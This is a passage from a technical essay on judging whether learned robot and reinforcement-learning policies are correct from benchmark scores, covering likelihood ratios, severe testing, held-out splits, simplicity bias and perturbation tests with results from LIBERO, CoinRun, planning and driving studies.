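2. A policy without the right rule would probably have failed there.
3. The untested instances call for the same rule.

The conclusion is that the policy is also correct on the untested instances. The success rate establishes the first premise, within sampling error, but does not support the other two. Whether a wrong policy would have failed depends on which instances the evaluator chose.

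Whether the untested instances require the same rule depends on the task family. In the earlier example with two waypoints, the right route changed after the fifth instance, so a policy could succeed on all of the first five and fail all the others. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method can improve generalisation in every task family without assumptions about how instances are related, because a tendency that helps in one family can hurt in another.

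Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only probable. A policy can have the right rule and apply it badly, as the Manhattan model with the nearly complete map did. But the argument usually fails earlier, at the claim that testing would have caught a wrong policy.

### Tests that a wrong policy would pass

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines four robot policies that score between 98.2% and 100% on LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. Each of its ten scenes contains six objects, and the standard test always asks for the same object in a given scene. A policy can therefore pass either by following the instruction or by recognising the scene and picking up the object it was trained to pick up there.

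To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object that was visible, within reach and present in the training data. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The best of the four, π0.5, completed the new request in 11.5% of trials. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded 5.8% of the time and another policy, GR00T N1.7, succeeded 3.3% of the time.

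The policies did respond to language. Replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success on the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%, and a simple readout could recover the newly requested object from the policies' internal activity. But that information rarely determined which object the arm went to. π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6% of runs when random nouns replaced the object names.

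Another group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, is harder to pass while ignoring the instruction, because several tasks share one scene and the starting view doesn't show which one to do. The four policies normally scored 97% or 98%, but they scored between 4% and 12% when given an unrelated sentence as the instruction. A policy that ignored its instructions could not have earned the normal score, so the second premise holds for that particular wrong policy.

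The argument doesn't hold for every wrong policy. *DeRail* (2026) changed the instruction partway through runs on LIBERO-Goal and discarded any movements the policy had already queued. π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of runs when the change came at step 10, but in 34.4% when it came at step 25. By step 25 the gripper may be close to the first object, and the policies often carried on towards it, sometimes finishing the wrong task. The ordinary score can't distinguish a policy that follows the instruction throughout from one that uses it only to start moving and then chooses its movements from the gripper's position.

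An evaluator therefore has to settle the second premise separately for each kind of wrong policy that might have learned to pass the benchmark.

### Evidence as a ratio

A *likelihood ratio* puts a number on how well a result separates a true claim from a false one. If $E$ is the result and $H$ is the claim,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)},$$

which is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem then says how far to change one's mind: multiply the odds on $H$ before the result by this ratio to get the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the score.

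The denominator is difficult to assess because "not $H$" covers many kinds of wrong policy. It averages the probability of the data over these policies, weighted by how plausible each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* describes the likelihoodists, a group of statisticians and philosophers who reject such averages as too subjective and compare only hypotheses that give the data an exact probability. Evaluating a policy requires some judgement about which failures are plausible, but we can state that judgement explicitly.

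In the mazes with cheese in the top right corner, suppose a policy has learned the right rule (find the cheese), memorised its training mazes, or learned a wrong rule (go to the corner), and that each is equally likely at the start. The policy then gets a high score on three tests in turn. The table gives the probability of a high score under each possibility. **All the numbers are invented.** The probability for the right rule is 0.9 rather than 1 because a policy may carry it out clumsily.

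| Test | Right rule | Memorised | Wrong rule | Likelihood ratio | Belief in right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | | | | 0.33 |
| Mazes very like the training ones | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| New mazes, cheese in the usual corner | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| New mazes, cheese elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.94 |

The first update is $0.9/(0.9+0.8+0.9) = 0.346$. Each later row updates the probabilities from the previous row, assuming the results are independent once the kind of rule is fixed.

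A high score on familiar mazes barely changes belief in the right rule. Ten such scores, even if we treated them as independent, would raise it only to 0.43, and no number of them could raise it past 0.5, because the corner rule predicts those successes equally well. The held-out test nearly eliminates memorisation but has the same limit of 0.5. Moving the cheese provides most of the evidence, and that test alone would have raised belief from 0.33 to 0.90.

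The test with the cheese moved could also have counted against the claim. If the policy had passed the first two tests and then scored low on this one, belief that it had learned the right rule would have dropped from 0.49 to 0.09.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data are good evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. A claim that meets both requirements has passed a *severe* test. A high score on near-copies of the training instances fails the second requirement, which is close to the second premise of the argument about policies.

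Severity depends on the claim as well as the test and its data, so the same result can be a severe test of a modest claim and a poor test of a bolder one. In Mayo's example, 100 temperature measurements of a body of water average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean exceeds 150 degrees passes with a severity of about 0.98. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that the mean exceeds 151 degrees and 0.16 for the claim that it exceeds 153.

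The same is true of the maze example. If a policy scores high on new mazes with the cheese in its usual corner, the claim that it hasn't just memorised its training mazes has passed a severe test, because a policy that had memorised them would have scored low with probability 0.95. But the claim that it has learned to find the cheese hasn't passed a severe test, because a policy that heads for the corner would have scored low with probability only 0.1.

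Mayo would nevertheless object to the calculation in the table. Her account doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, and she rejects likelihood ratios as a measure of how well a claim has been tested, partly because people usually compute them against a single convenient rival. In an example she takes from her critics, someone observes one white swan. This is impossible if all swans are black and quite likely if 90% are white, so the ratio is infinite, but one white swan is hardly a severe test of the 90% figure. The same problem arises if a held-out test favours "the robot policy is correct" over "it memorised everything" by 18 to 1, but nobody has considered that the policy may have learned a wrong general rule.

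The table considers only one. If the cheese was the only yellow object in every maze, a fourth possibility is that the policy learned to go to yellow things. This rule passes all three tests with probability 0.9. With four equally likely possibilities at the start, belief in the right rule ends at 0.49 instead of 0.94. The 0.94 depended on which alternatives were listed. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's observation that some rival always fits perfectly, namely that things had to turn out exactly as they did. For policies, this rival could actually exist, as a lookup table containing every tested instance.

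How the evaluator chose the test also affects the strength of the evidence. In a blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo describes a drug company whose trial fails and whose analysts then search subgroups until one shows a benefit. Such a search would probably find an apparent benefit even if the drug did nothing. A developer who tries a policy on a dozen groups of tasks and reports the one it passes is doing much the same. The finding has low severity even if the claim is true, so a benchmark score can be poor evidence that a policy is correct even when it is.

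The two approaches agree on more than this dispute suggests. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) treats the ratio of a test's detection rate to its false-alarm rate as a partial measure of severity, and notes that the ratio leaves out which specific error the test was meant to detect. An evaluator can supply this information by reporting, with the score, which wrong rules the test could have exposed.

### When deployment matches the test

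A high success rate may be enough if the policy will only be used on the kind of instances it was tested on. For example, a policy that always runs to the right plays CoinRun well as long as every coin stays on the right.

This is correct, and it leads to a better argument, in which a claim about sampling replaces the second and third premises. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions that are enough to infer a model's average performance on new data from its benchmark score: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. None of these conditions concerns what rule the model learned.

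In exchange, the conclusion covers only the average over that distribution, not every instance, and holds only while the distribution stays the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that each extension of the conclusion, to other benchmarks or to the task in general, requires further conditions with their own evidence.

Matching a distribution is also hard. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images had been collected. If a deliberate copy can differ enough to cause such a drop, a kitchen is unlikely to match a simulated table by accident. A household robot's owner will also eventually ask for one of the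 other five objects.

How far the objection holds depends on who controls the task instances the robot faces. At a factory station that presents the same parts in the same fixture, the average success rate over tested conditions may be enough. For a robot that takes instructions from the public, someone has to show that the tested conditions match those it will face.

### Do networks prefer the right rule?

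The maze example started with equal odds on a rule and a list of memorised answers. This may understate the odds that a neural network learns the rule, because there is good evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions, and a rule is usually simpler than a list.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested how neural networks generalize on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and had to predict the function's output on the other 64. About 18 quintillion ($2^{64}$) functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The networks did far better than chance when the true function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

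To test whether a preference for simplicity was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by widening the spread of the network's initial weights. Accuracy on simple functions fell. Even with the weaker preference, the network was about $10^{25}$ times more likely to start out expressing one of the simplest functions than an average one, but complex functions outnumber simple ones so heavily that this wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

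In the maze example, a preference for simplicity changes the starting odds. If it makes memorisation ten times less likely than either general rule, belief in the right rule, "find the cheese", starts at 0.48 instead of 0.33. But if "go to the corner" is the simpler of the two general rules and starts out twice as likely as "find the cheese", belief in the right rule starts at 0.32, slightly lower than with no preference for simplicity.

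Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when the simpler rule wins. They model a network as choosing the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's inaccuracy costs. As an invented case, suppose the right rule takes 500 more bits to describe than a shortcut and saves 0.05 bits per example. The network should switch to it after $500/0.05 = 10{,}000$ examples. If the saving is only 0.001 bits, the switch takes 500,000.

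If the shortcut fits the training data perfectly, the agent gains nothing by switching away from it, so it never does. On this model, an agent that has only seen coins at the far right has no reason to learn anything about coins, even after another million such levels. This agrees with the CoinRun results, where the agent missed the coin less often once a few training levels placed it elsewhere.

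Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits that also carried a misleading colour and an arbitrary watermark. As predicted, the features the networks relied on changed with the amount of data. A preference for simplicity can also help, by keeping a network away from complicated cues such as the watermarks. Both studies concern networks that label inputs, whereas a policy's actions determine what it sees next. The results still give some reason for optimism about memorisation in policies, but the details are less certain to carry over.

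A preference for simplicity therefore supports the second premise against one kind of wrong policy and can undermine it against another. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites earlier work by D'Amour and colleagues, which found that in many areas of machine learning, models with equivalent training performance behave differently in deployment. If a preference for simplicity reliably led to the intended rule, they would have found much less of this variation.

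### Is the demand impossible to meet?

No finite number of rollouts can prove that a policy solves infinitely many instances. But every experiment falls short of proof, so evaluators could reasonably ignore this objection if it were the only one to success rates.

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted that tests can't prove a general theory and held that a theory earns its standing by surviving severe attempts to refute it. Mayo (2006) argues that Popper's purely deductive tools couldn't show that a given test was severe, because this requires knowing how probable a pass would be if the theory were false. Experimenters can often estimate that probability by training a policy known to be wrong and checking whether it passes the benchmark. The lookup table that grasped all 30 cups was one such policy.

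Physicists have managed without proof by gathering evidence for one limited part of a theory at a time. Mayo describes the eclipse observations that tested Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. Physicists first asked whether the deflection exceeded the smaller Newtonian value, and then whether the sun's gravity caused it. Defenders of Newton proposed other explanations, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's theory did, and physicists had to refute these separately. A precise estimate of the deflection came only in the 1960s, from radio observations of quasars.

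No test can be expected to catch every wrong rule, but it is fair to ask which ones it could have caught. The conclusion must then be narrower, such as "this policy doesn't depend on the cheese being in the corner". Running more rollouts is the wrong way to show that a policy is correct on every task. The guarantee for the Blocksworld policy came from an argument about the form of its rules, without any rollouts.

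### What a low score shows

A low score is much stronger evidence that a policy is incorrect than a high score is that it is correct, because if the policy and simulator are deterministic, a single failure proves the policy incorrect. This doesn't depend on what other policies would have done or what the untested instances are like. A benchmark that takes little compute can therefore reject most bad policies early, which is enough to justify running it.

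A failure can show that a policy is incorrect, but this doesn't make a high success rate stronger evidence that it is correct. Similarly, failing an eyesight test is a good reason to refuse someone a driving licence, but passing it isn't enough to grant one. A failure counts against the policy only if the instance belongs to the task family and is solvable, and the success check is right. Some LIBERO files are unsolvable because they put the object beyond the arm's reach.

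A low score doesn't identify the cause either, as the Manhattan models showed. In the maze example, a low score on familiar mazes has probability 0.1 under the right rule, 0.2 under memorisation and 0.1 under the corner rule. It lowers belief in the right rule only from 0.33 to 0.25, even though it may be enough to show that the policy isn't correct.

Drawing a conclusion about the task itself from low scores is harder still. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 submitted models tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for layoffs. Some researchers wondered whether such outcomes were unpredictable. That would follow from the scores only if the models were varied enough, there was enough data, and the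 survey included the relevant facts. A robotics team whose policies all fail at a task has the same things to check, starting with the number of demonstrations and whether the camera can see the object.

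## Held-out tasks: what each kind of split can show

A held-out split keeps some task instances out of training so that an evaluator can test the policy on them. This is the standard way to detect memorisation, and some splits can also show that the policy has learned a wrong general rule. The faults a split can detect depend on how the test instances differ from the training ones.

### Four kinds of split

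Take a simulator with two adjustable settings, friction and gravity. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training covers friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. The policy therefore never meets low friction and low gravity together. An evaluator could then test it on

- *new random draws* from the settings that training used,
- *in-between values*, if training skipped part of a range, such as friction from 0.7 to 0.8,
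- *new combinations* of familiar values, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5,
- *values beyond the training range*, such as friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5.

Each of these catches some wrong policies and lets others through:

| Test instances | A wrong policy that can fail | A wrong policy that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| New random draws | One that stored answers for particular levels | One that always runs right, if the coin is always on the right |
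| In-between values | One that works only at the exact values it trained on | One that blends neighbouring cases and has no rule beyond them |
| New combinations | One that recognises a scene and does what it always did there | One that copes with familiar values only |
| Values beyond the range | One that blends stored cases, or can keep track of only a few objects | One whose mistake concerns a feature that the split left alone |

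When robots were asked for a different object in a familiar LIBERO scene, the experiment tested a new combination, because the scene and the object had both appeared in training but not together. An example for the last row is a CoinRun agent that always runs right. It could pass a test on levels twice as long as any in training, because the coin is still at the right-hand end.

Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by difficulty. They expect the easiest to be values of an ordered quantity, such as friction, that fall between those seen in training. New combinations involving unordered features, such as colour schemes, come next, followed by values of an ordered quantity outside the training range. The hardest case is an entirely new value of an unordered feature, such as a game mode the policy has never played. They see no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to handle entirely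 new values correctly without help, such as experience of related environments or a network design that builds in the right assumption.

On many benchmarks, the evaluator can't choose among these tests. If the only control is a seed that determines everything about a level, the evaluator can vary the number of training levels but can't request a level with a moved coin. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 21 used generators of this kind, some alongside finer controls. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining seeded generation with finer controls, so that the generator supplies variety while the researcher sets the features under test.

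### New levels from the same generator

The best-known early experiments on held-out levels used video games. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of CoinRun levels and random mazes, then tested them on new levels from the same generators. These are the percentages of levels completed by the better of the two networks they compared on CoinRun, which also had a memory when it played the mazes:

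| Training levels | CoinRun: training | CoinRun: new levels | Mazes: training | Mazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The agent trained on only 100 CoinRun levels completed 99.4% of those levels and 66.6% of new ones. Across different numbers of training levels, agents completed 97% to 100% of the levels they trained on and 67% to 98% of new ones. In the mazes, the gap between scores on training levels and new ones was still sizeable with 20,000 training levels and had closed by 128,000.

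These results also show that varied training can produce generalisation. An agent that completes 97.8% of levels it has never seen can't be relying on stored answers for them. Adding more levels sometimes improved the training score too. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins to collect, the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills the agent can use on the harder ones.

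The best CoinRun agent failed on about one new level in 60, so it wasn't correct on the whole family of levels. Because the coin was always at the right end of the level, none of the CoinRun scores in the table could rule out an agent that had only learned to run to the right.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted to the small sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

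In another experiment, the agents always played the same sequence of levels and had to complete each one to reach the next. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, although they rarely got past the 20th. Their training scores rose steadily, but when the researchers then presented levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

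A generalisation gap can be small because the agent performs badly on both training and test tasks, as happened in some Procgen games. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and that the gap is misleading when the test instances are easier or harder than the training ones. They recommend using the gap in addition to the test score.

Recent work has found that variety in training helps robot policies too. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* started with a VLA policy that already had some success, trained it further on a set of simulated tasks, and tested it on held-out tasks. Training on more tasks, and more varied ones, improved the policy's performance on the held-out tasks, including those with new scenes and new types of object.

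Retraining the policy on its own successful runs helped much less than training a critic to estimate how promising each action is and using those estimates to choose or improve the policy's actions. The number of practice tasks mattered, and it was also crucial that the tasks required different strategies.

"Unseen" in this study means unseen during practice. The initial policy had already learned from a large body of other data, which may have included similar tasks, so the appropriate baseline is its score on the same test tasks before practice.

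### Much larger instances

In planning, an evaluator can go beyond the training range by adding objects. Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020), in *Generalized Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on tiny problems and tested them on much bigger ones:

| Domain | Training instances | Test instances |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4 blocks | 5 to 100 blocks |
| Gripper (a two-armed robot carries balls between rooms) | 3 balls | 5 to 200 balls |
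| Ferry | 2 to 3 cars | 2 to 120 cars |
| Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages) | 1 to 2 packages | 8 to 40 packages |

The network can accept a problem of any size because it represents each state as a graph, with one node per object, and applies the same small functions to every node and link. This lets it run on a problem with 100 blocks, but doesn't guarantee that it will choose good moves.

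The policies generalised well in Blocksworld, Gripper, Ferry and a domain about satellites. Rivlin and colleagues combined each policy with a search program, but in these four domains, following the policy's preferred moves without search solved all but the hardest instances. In Gripper, the policy learned to carry two balls per trip, which is the best strategy for any number of balls.

The Logistics policy did well on instances of the training size and failed on much larger ones. Rivlin and colleagues suspect it failed because packages share vehicles, so sending a truck to collect one package can disrupt the delivery of another. Such conflicts can hardly arise with one or two packages, so testing on more small instances would not have revealed the problem.

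Large instances can also expose a policy that undoes its own work, like the broken Blocksworld policy described earlier. Rivlin and colleagues saw their policies move back and forth between states, particularly on large instances, and reduced this by giving the network the previous state as well as the current one.

A fair test on larger problems needs a time limit that grows with the problem, or even a correct policy will run out of time. During training, Rivlin and colleagues allowed five times as many steps as a plan for a simplified version of the problem would take. Reporting how often the policy succeeds without search also helps, because a search that tries many alternatives can compensate for a poor policy.

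Tests on larger problems have since become much harder. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies on the instances of a 2023 planning competition, including a Blocksworld problem with 488 blocks. The policies outperformed LAMA, a strong conventional planner.

These policies also rely on search. At each decision, a short lookahead explores future states and keeps only those containing a fact that hasn't come up earlier in the search. The network then chooses one of these states to go to, and it may be several moves away. For the largest problems, Aichmüller and colleagues used a faster lookahead that treats objects of the same type as interchangeable when it checks for new facts. This version lacks the original's guarantee of solving certain simple problems. A good result at 488 blocks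 is strong evidence that a policy doesn't depend on towers being short, but it doesn't cover every height, as the proof for the two-rule Blocksworld policy does.

### Filling in and going beyond

The instances in an inductive family are numbered, so it is easy to see whether a test fills in missing instances or goes beyond the last training instance. Subramanian and colleagues tested the ability to go beyond it with GenRL, their original method for learning a function that turns each instance's policy into the next. The robot arm trained on moving the top four blocks of an eight-block tower and was tested on moving the bottom four. By the 90% standard described earlier, GenRL was the only method they tried that solved all eight instances.

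They also compared methods on navigation tasks in which the starting position moved to the right from one instance to the next. In one family, the goal stayed still and the agent had to avoid an obstacle. A single network that received the instance's number as an extra input solved nine of the ten training instances and none of the unseen ones. GenRL solved all ten training instances and ten unseen ones.

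In a simpler family, the start and the goal moved together, so nearly the same path worked every time. GenRL solved four unseen instances from this family, while PSMP, an earlier method that uses one policy for all instances, solved eight. Adapting the policy helped only where the instances required different behaviour.

The follow-up study from June 2026 instead tests on instances that fall between the training instances. Its method, DIBS, trains on instances at regular intervals and always includes the first and the last. If the family runs from 0 to 20 and the interval is 5, the training instances are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so every test instance is within two steps of one of them.

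DIBS trains a separate "teacher" policy for each training instance by reinforcement learning. It then fits one function, of the same form as GenRL's, to generate policies that imitate the teachers. Subramanian and colleagues compared DIBS with plain behavioural cloning, in which a single network learns from all the teachers' pooled examples.

On the tasks with five successive targets, plain cloning did well on the training instances, even as their number grew, but poorly on unseen ones. Across all the benchmarks, it solved about a quarter as many training instances as DIBS and no unseen instances. DIBS solved about six times as many unseen instances as GenRL. Subramanian and colleagues attribute plain cloning's failure to its lack of information about how the policy should change between instances. The number of solved instances doesn't show how badly plain cloning failed, because an instance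 with 89% success counts as unsolved, just like one with 0%.

Good policies for the individual instances weren't enough for DIBS either. It trains each teacher with a penalty for differing from the previous one. When Subramanian and colleagues removed this penalty in a simulated drone task, the number of unseen instances solved in the best run fell from 26 to 3. Many different policies can solve the same instance, and if neighbouring teachers solve theirs in unrelated ways, one function can't easily connect them.

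DIBS always trains on the last instance, so these results don't show what happens after it. Beyond that point, errors build up each time the function is applied, and no later training instance limits them.

Filling in between training instances can also fail if the right route changes abruptly, as in the earlier example with two waypoints. In a similar family with an obstacle, a single function often sent the agent the same way every time. Subramanian and colleagues solved this by grouping the teachers by route and fitting a function to each group. But if instance 5 needs the left route and instance 10 the right one, the training data don't show where between them the route changes.

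### How a split can fail

A split is only useful if the test instances are really new, and different seeds don't guarantee that. As noted earlier, there are only 192 ways to connect a 3-by-3 grid of rooms into a maze. If a training set contains 1,000 mazes of that size and every layout is equally likely, the chance that a new maze has a layout missing from the training set is

$$\left(\tfrac{191}{192}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.5\% .$$

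Nearly every test maze then has the same layout as a training maze, perhaps with a different start and goal. On a 5-by-5 grid, the chance that a test maze repeats one of 1,000 training layouts is about one in 560,000. An evaluator who uses both sizes should therefore report the results for each separately. LIBERO's usual test tasks have the same fault as the smaller mazes, because they are near-copies of its training tasks.

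A generator can also produce a huge number of levels without varying the features that matter to the task. CoinRun, for example, always puts the coin in the same place. To judge a test set's variety, one has to count the different values of each of these features, as well as the levels.

Even a good test set loses its value if developers use it to choose the policy. Training produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and a developer might test them all and report the best score. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 50 instances each, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 80%. If the results are independent, the best score will average about 90%. The extra ten points are luck and would disappear on new instances.

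The usual solution is to divide the instances into three sets. The developer trains on the first, uses the second (the *validation set*) to choose the checkpoint and settings, and runs only the final choice on the third. For DIBS, Subramanian and colleagues chose the main settings using only the training instances, which also keeps the test instances out of that choice. But the training score can be a poor predictor of performance on new instances, as it was in the mazes with partly flipped rewards.

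### Distance to the nearest training instance

A single score for a whole test set doesn't show whether the policy succeeds mainly on instances close to its training data. To find out, the evaluator can measure how far each test instance $x$ is from the nearest instance in the training set $T$:

$$\delta(x) = \min_{t \in T} d(x,t) ,$$

where $d$ is some measure of how different two instances are. In the cup-grasping experiment, it could be the distance between cup positions. The evaluator then compares success rates at different distances. Here is an invented example with two policies:

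| Distance to nearest training position | Share of tests | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 to 3 cm | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Over 3 cm | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| All tests | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Both policies score 80% overall, but A's success depends on the cup being near a training position. If every test cup were more than 3 cm from the nearest training position, A would score 20% and B would still score 80%. This suggests that A copies stored movements, though the distant positions might also be harder to reach. Training another policy on some of those distant positions would help distinguish these explanations.

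The distance measure has to reflect the features that matter. Two scenes can have identical images but different instructions, so a distance based on images alone would be zero even though the robot has a different job. Distance also doesn't replace the classification of splits, because two settings can be almost equally far from the training data but test different things. In the friction and gravity example, the new combination (0.5, 0.5) is 0.50 from the nearest training setting, and (1.1, 1.5), which is outside the training range of both friction and gravity, is 0.51 away.

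Checking distances requires access to the training data. If a VLA policy was trained on a large collection gathered by others, an outside evaluator may be unable to search that collection for similar tasks, and so can't be sure that a test task is new.

### What a failure on held-out tasks means

A policy can fail on held-out instances because of how it was trained rather than what type of policy it is. Several studies had concluded that policies written as short programs generalise better than neural networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined those studies' experiments and found that some of the failing networks could generalise after simple changes to their training.

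One experiment used a car-racing simulator called TORCS. At each step, the neural network received the reward

$$\beta\, V\cos\theta \;-\; |V\sin\theta| \;-\; V|d| ,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between its direction and the track's, and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The earlier study had used $\beta = 1$. Rajabpour and colleagues halved it, which reduced the reward for speed along the track and left the penalties unchanged. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds:

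| Track | Program | Network, $\beta = 1$ | Network, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 |

The original network was the fastest on the training track but crashed on both new ones. The researchers trained 30 more cautious networks, which were slower. Thirteen learned to complete the training track, and of those, ten also completed G-Track-2 and nine completed E-Road. The original network had learned to drive well on a track where it rarely needed to slow down. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs generalised because they were slower, and that they would have crashed too if they had been better at maximising the same reward.

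In a second experiment, agents learned tasks on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and were then tested on grids of 100 by 100. A network that saw the whole grid solved the small mazes perfectly but scored zero on the large ones. The programs had received information only about the cells next to the agent. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same restricted view, plus a record of its last action, it scored perfectly on the large grids in four of the five tasks. These included the maze, where an agent with this view can follow the right-hand wall. In the fifth task, its average score fell from 0.59 to 0.04.

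A failure on held-out instances therefore shows that a particular policy is incorrect, but not that networks of that kind can't learn the task, since the cause may be the reward or irrelevant information in the observations. Testing the fix, a cautious reward, on further tracks would give better evidence that it works in general, because the researchers already knew that earlier networks had crashed on these ones.

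These changes don't always suffice. In a parking task, a car had to leave a space between two others. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues compared neural networks with programs that switch between a few fixed manoeuvres:

| | Networks | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in training | 86% | 26% |
| Success rate in the test | 18% | 16% |
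| Policies that solved all 100 test starts | 0 of 15 | 2 of 30 |

The networks had a slightly higher test score but a generalisation gap of 68 points, compared with 10 for the programs. Only programs met the criterion in the last row, which is the closest to correctness. But the samples are small. If one network in 15 could solve every start, a sample of 15 would still contain none about 36% of the time.

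## Changing one feature of the task at a time

A held-out split usually changes several features of the task at once, so a failure doesn't show which of them caused it. A perturbation test changes only one feature of an instance that the policy already solves.

An early example comes from Amidar, an Atari game in which a player walks around a grid of lines, avoiding enemies and scoring for each line segment covered for the first time. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that did well from the game's normal start. They then filled in one segment, as though the player had already walked along it, and changed nothing else. The agent's score dropped to roughly a tenth of what it usually was, even though the change left the agent one segment closer to completing the level.

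### States the agent could not have met

Witty and colleagues divide the states of a game into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the trained agent reaches when it plays as usual. *Off-policy* states are those it could reach by playing differently. *Unreachable* states are valid under the rules, but no sequence of moves leads to them from the normal start. In Amidar, a segment fills only when the player walks along it, so no ordinary game begins with one filled.

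Unreachable states matter because an agent could, in principle, visit every reachable state during training and store the best move for each. Such a lookup table would play perfectly from any on-policy or off-policy state, and only a test from an unreachable state could show that it hadn't generalised. Unreachable states also help an outside evaluator who has no record of the training runs, since training in the ordinary game can't have included them.

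Evaluators had usually produced unfamiliar states by making the agent take random moves or by handing it a game that a person had started. These methods change the player's position, the enemies' positions and the filled segments at once. To test these features separately, Witty and colleagues built their own version of the game, in which they could set each one directly. They removed enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a segment, filled one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else. The agent did worst with filled segments and with new starting places. In both cases it mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it completed a single segment.

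A low score after a change could just mean that the changed game is harder. To check, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each changed version. The agent trained with filled segments reached 77% of the original agent's normal score, and the one trained with new starting places reached 90%. Extra difficulty therefore can't explain a nine-tenths drop in score.

The same check worked badly for missing enemies. The agent trained on that version earned only 14% of the normal score, although fewer enemies should, if anything, make the game easier. Presumably it had learned badly. A specially trained agent's score is therefore only a lower bound on the best possible score.

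More varied experience helped the original agent. When each training game began with 50 random moves, scores on all the changed versions nearly doubled. Longer training on the ordinary game raised the agent's score on that game but slightly lowered its scores on the changed versions.

### Working out the right response first

To interpret a perturbation test, the evaluator has to know what a policy with the right rule would do after the change. If someone moves the cup, the arm has to reach somewhere else, and if the instruction now names the bowl, it has to pick up the bowl. But the arm should do the same as before if someone turns up the lights or says "set the cup on the plate" instead of "put the cup on the plate".

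Different wrong policies fail these two kinds of test:

| Policy | Lighting, table texture or wording changes | Target moves, or the instruction names another object |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the right rule | Passes | Passes |
| Replays a stored movement for the scene | Can pass | Fails |
| Ignores instructions | Passes all tests of wording | Fails when the instruction names another object |
| Relies on an irrelevant detail, such as the table's colour | Fails if that detail changes | Can pass |

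Rewording an instruction has no effect on a policy that ignores it. To test whether a policy follows instructions, an evaluator therefore needs one test that rewords the request and another that asks for something else.

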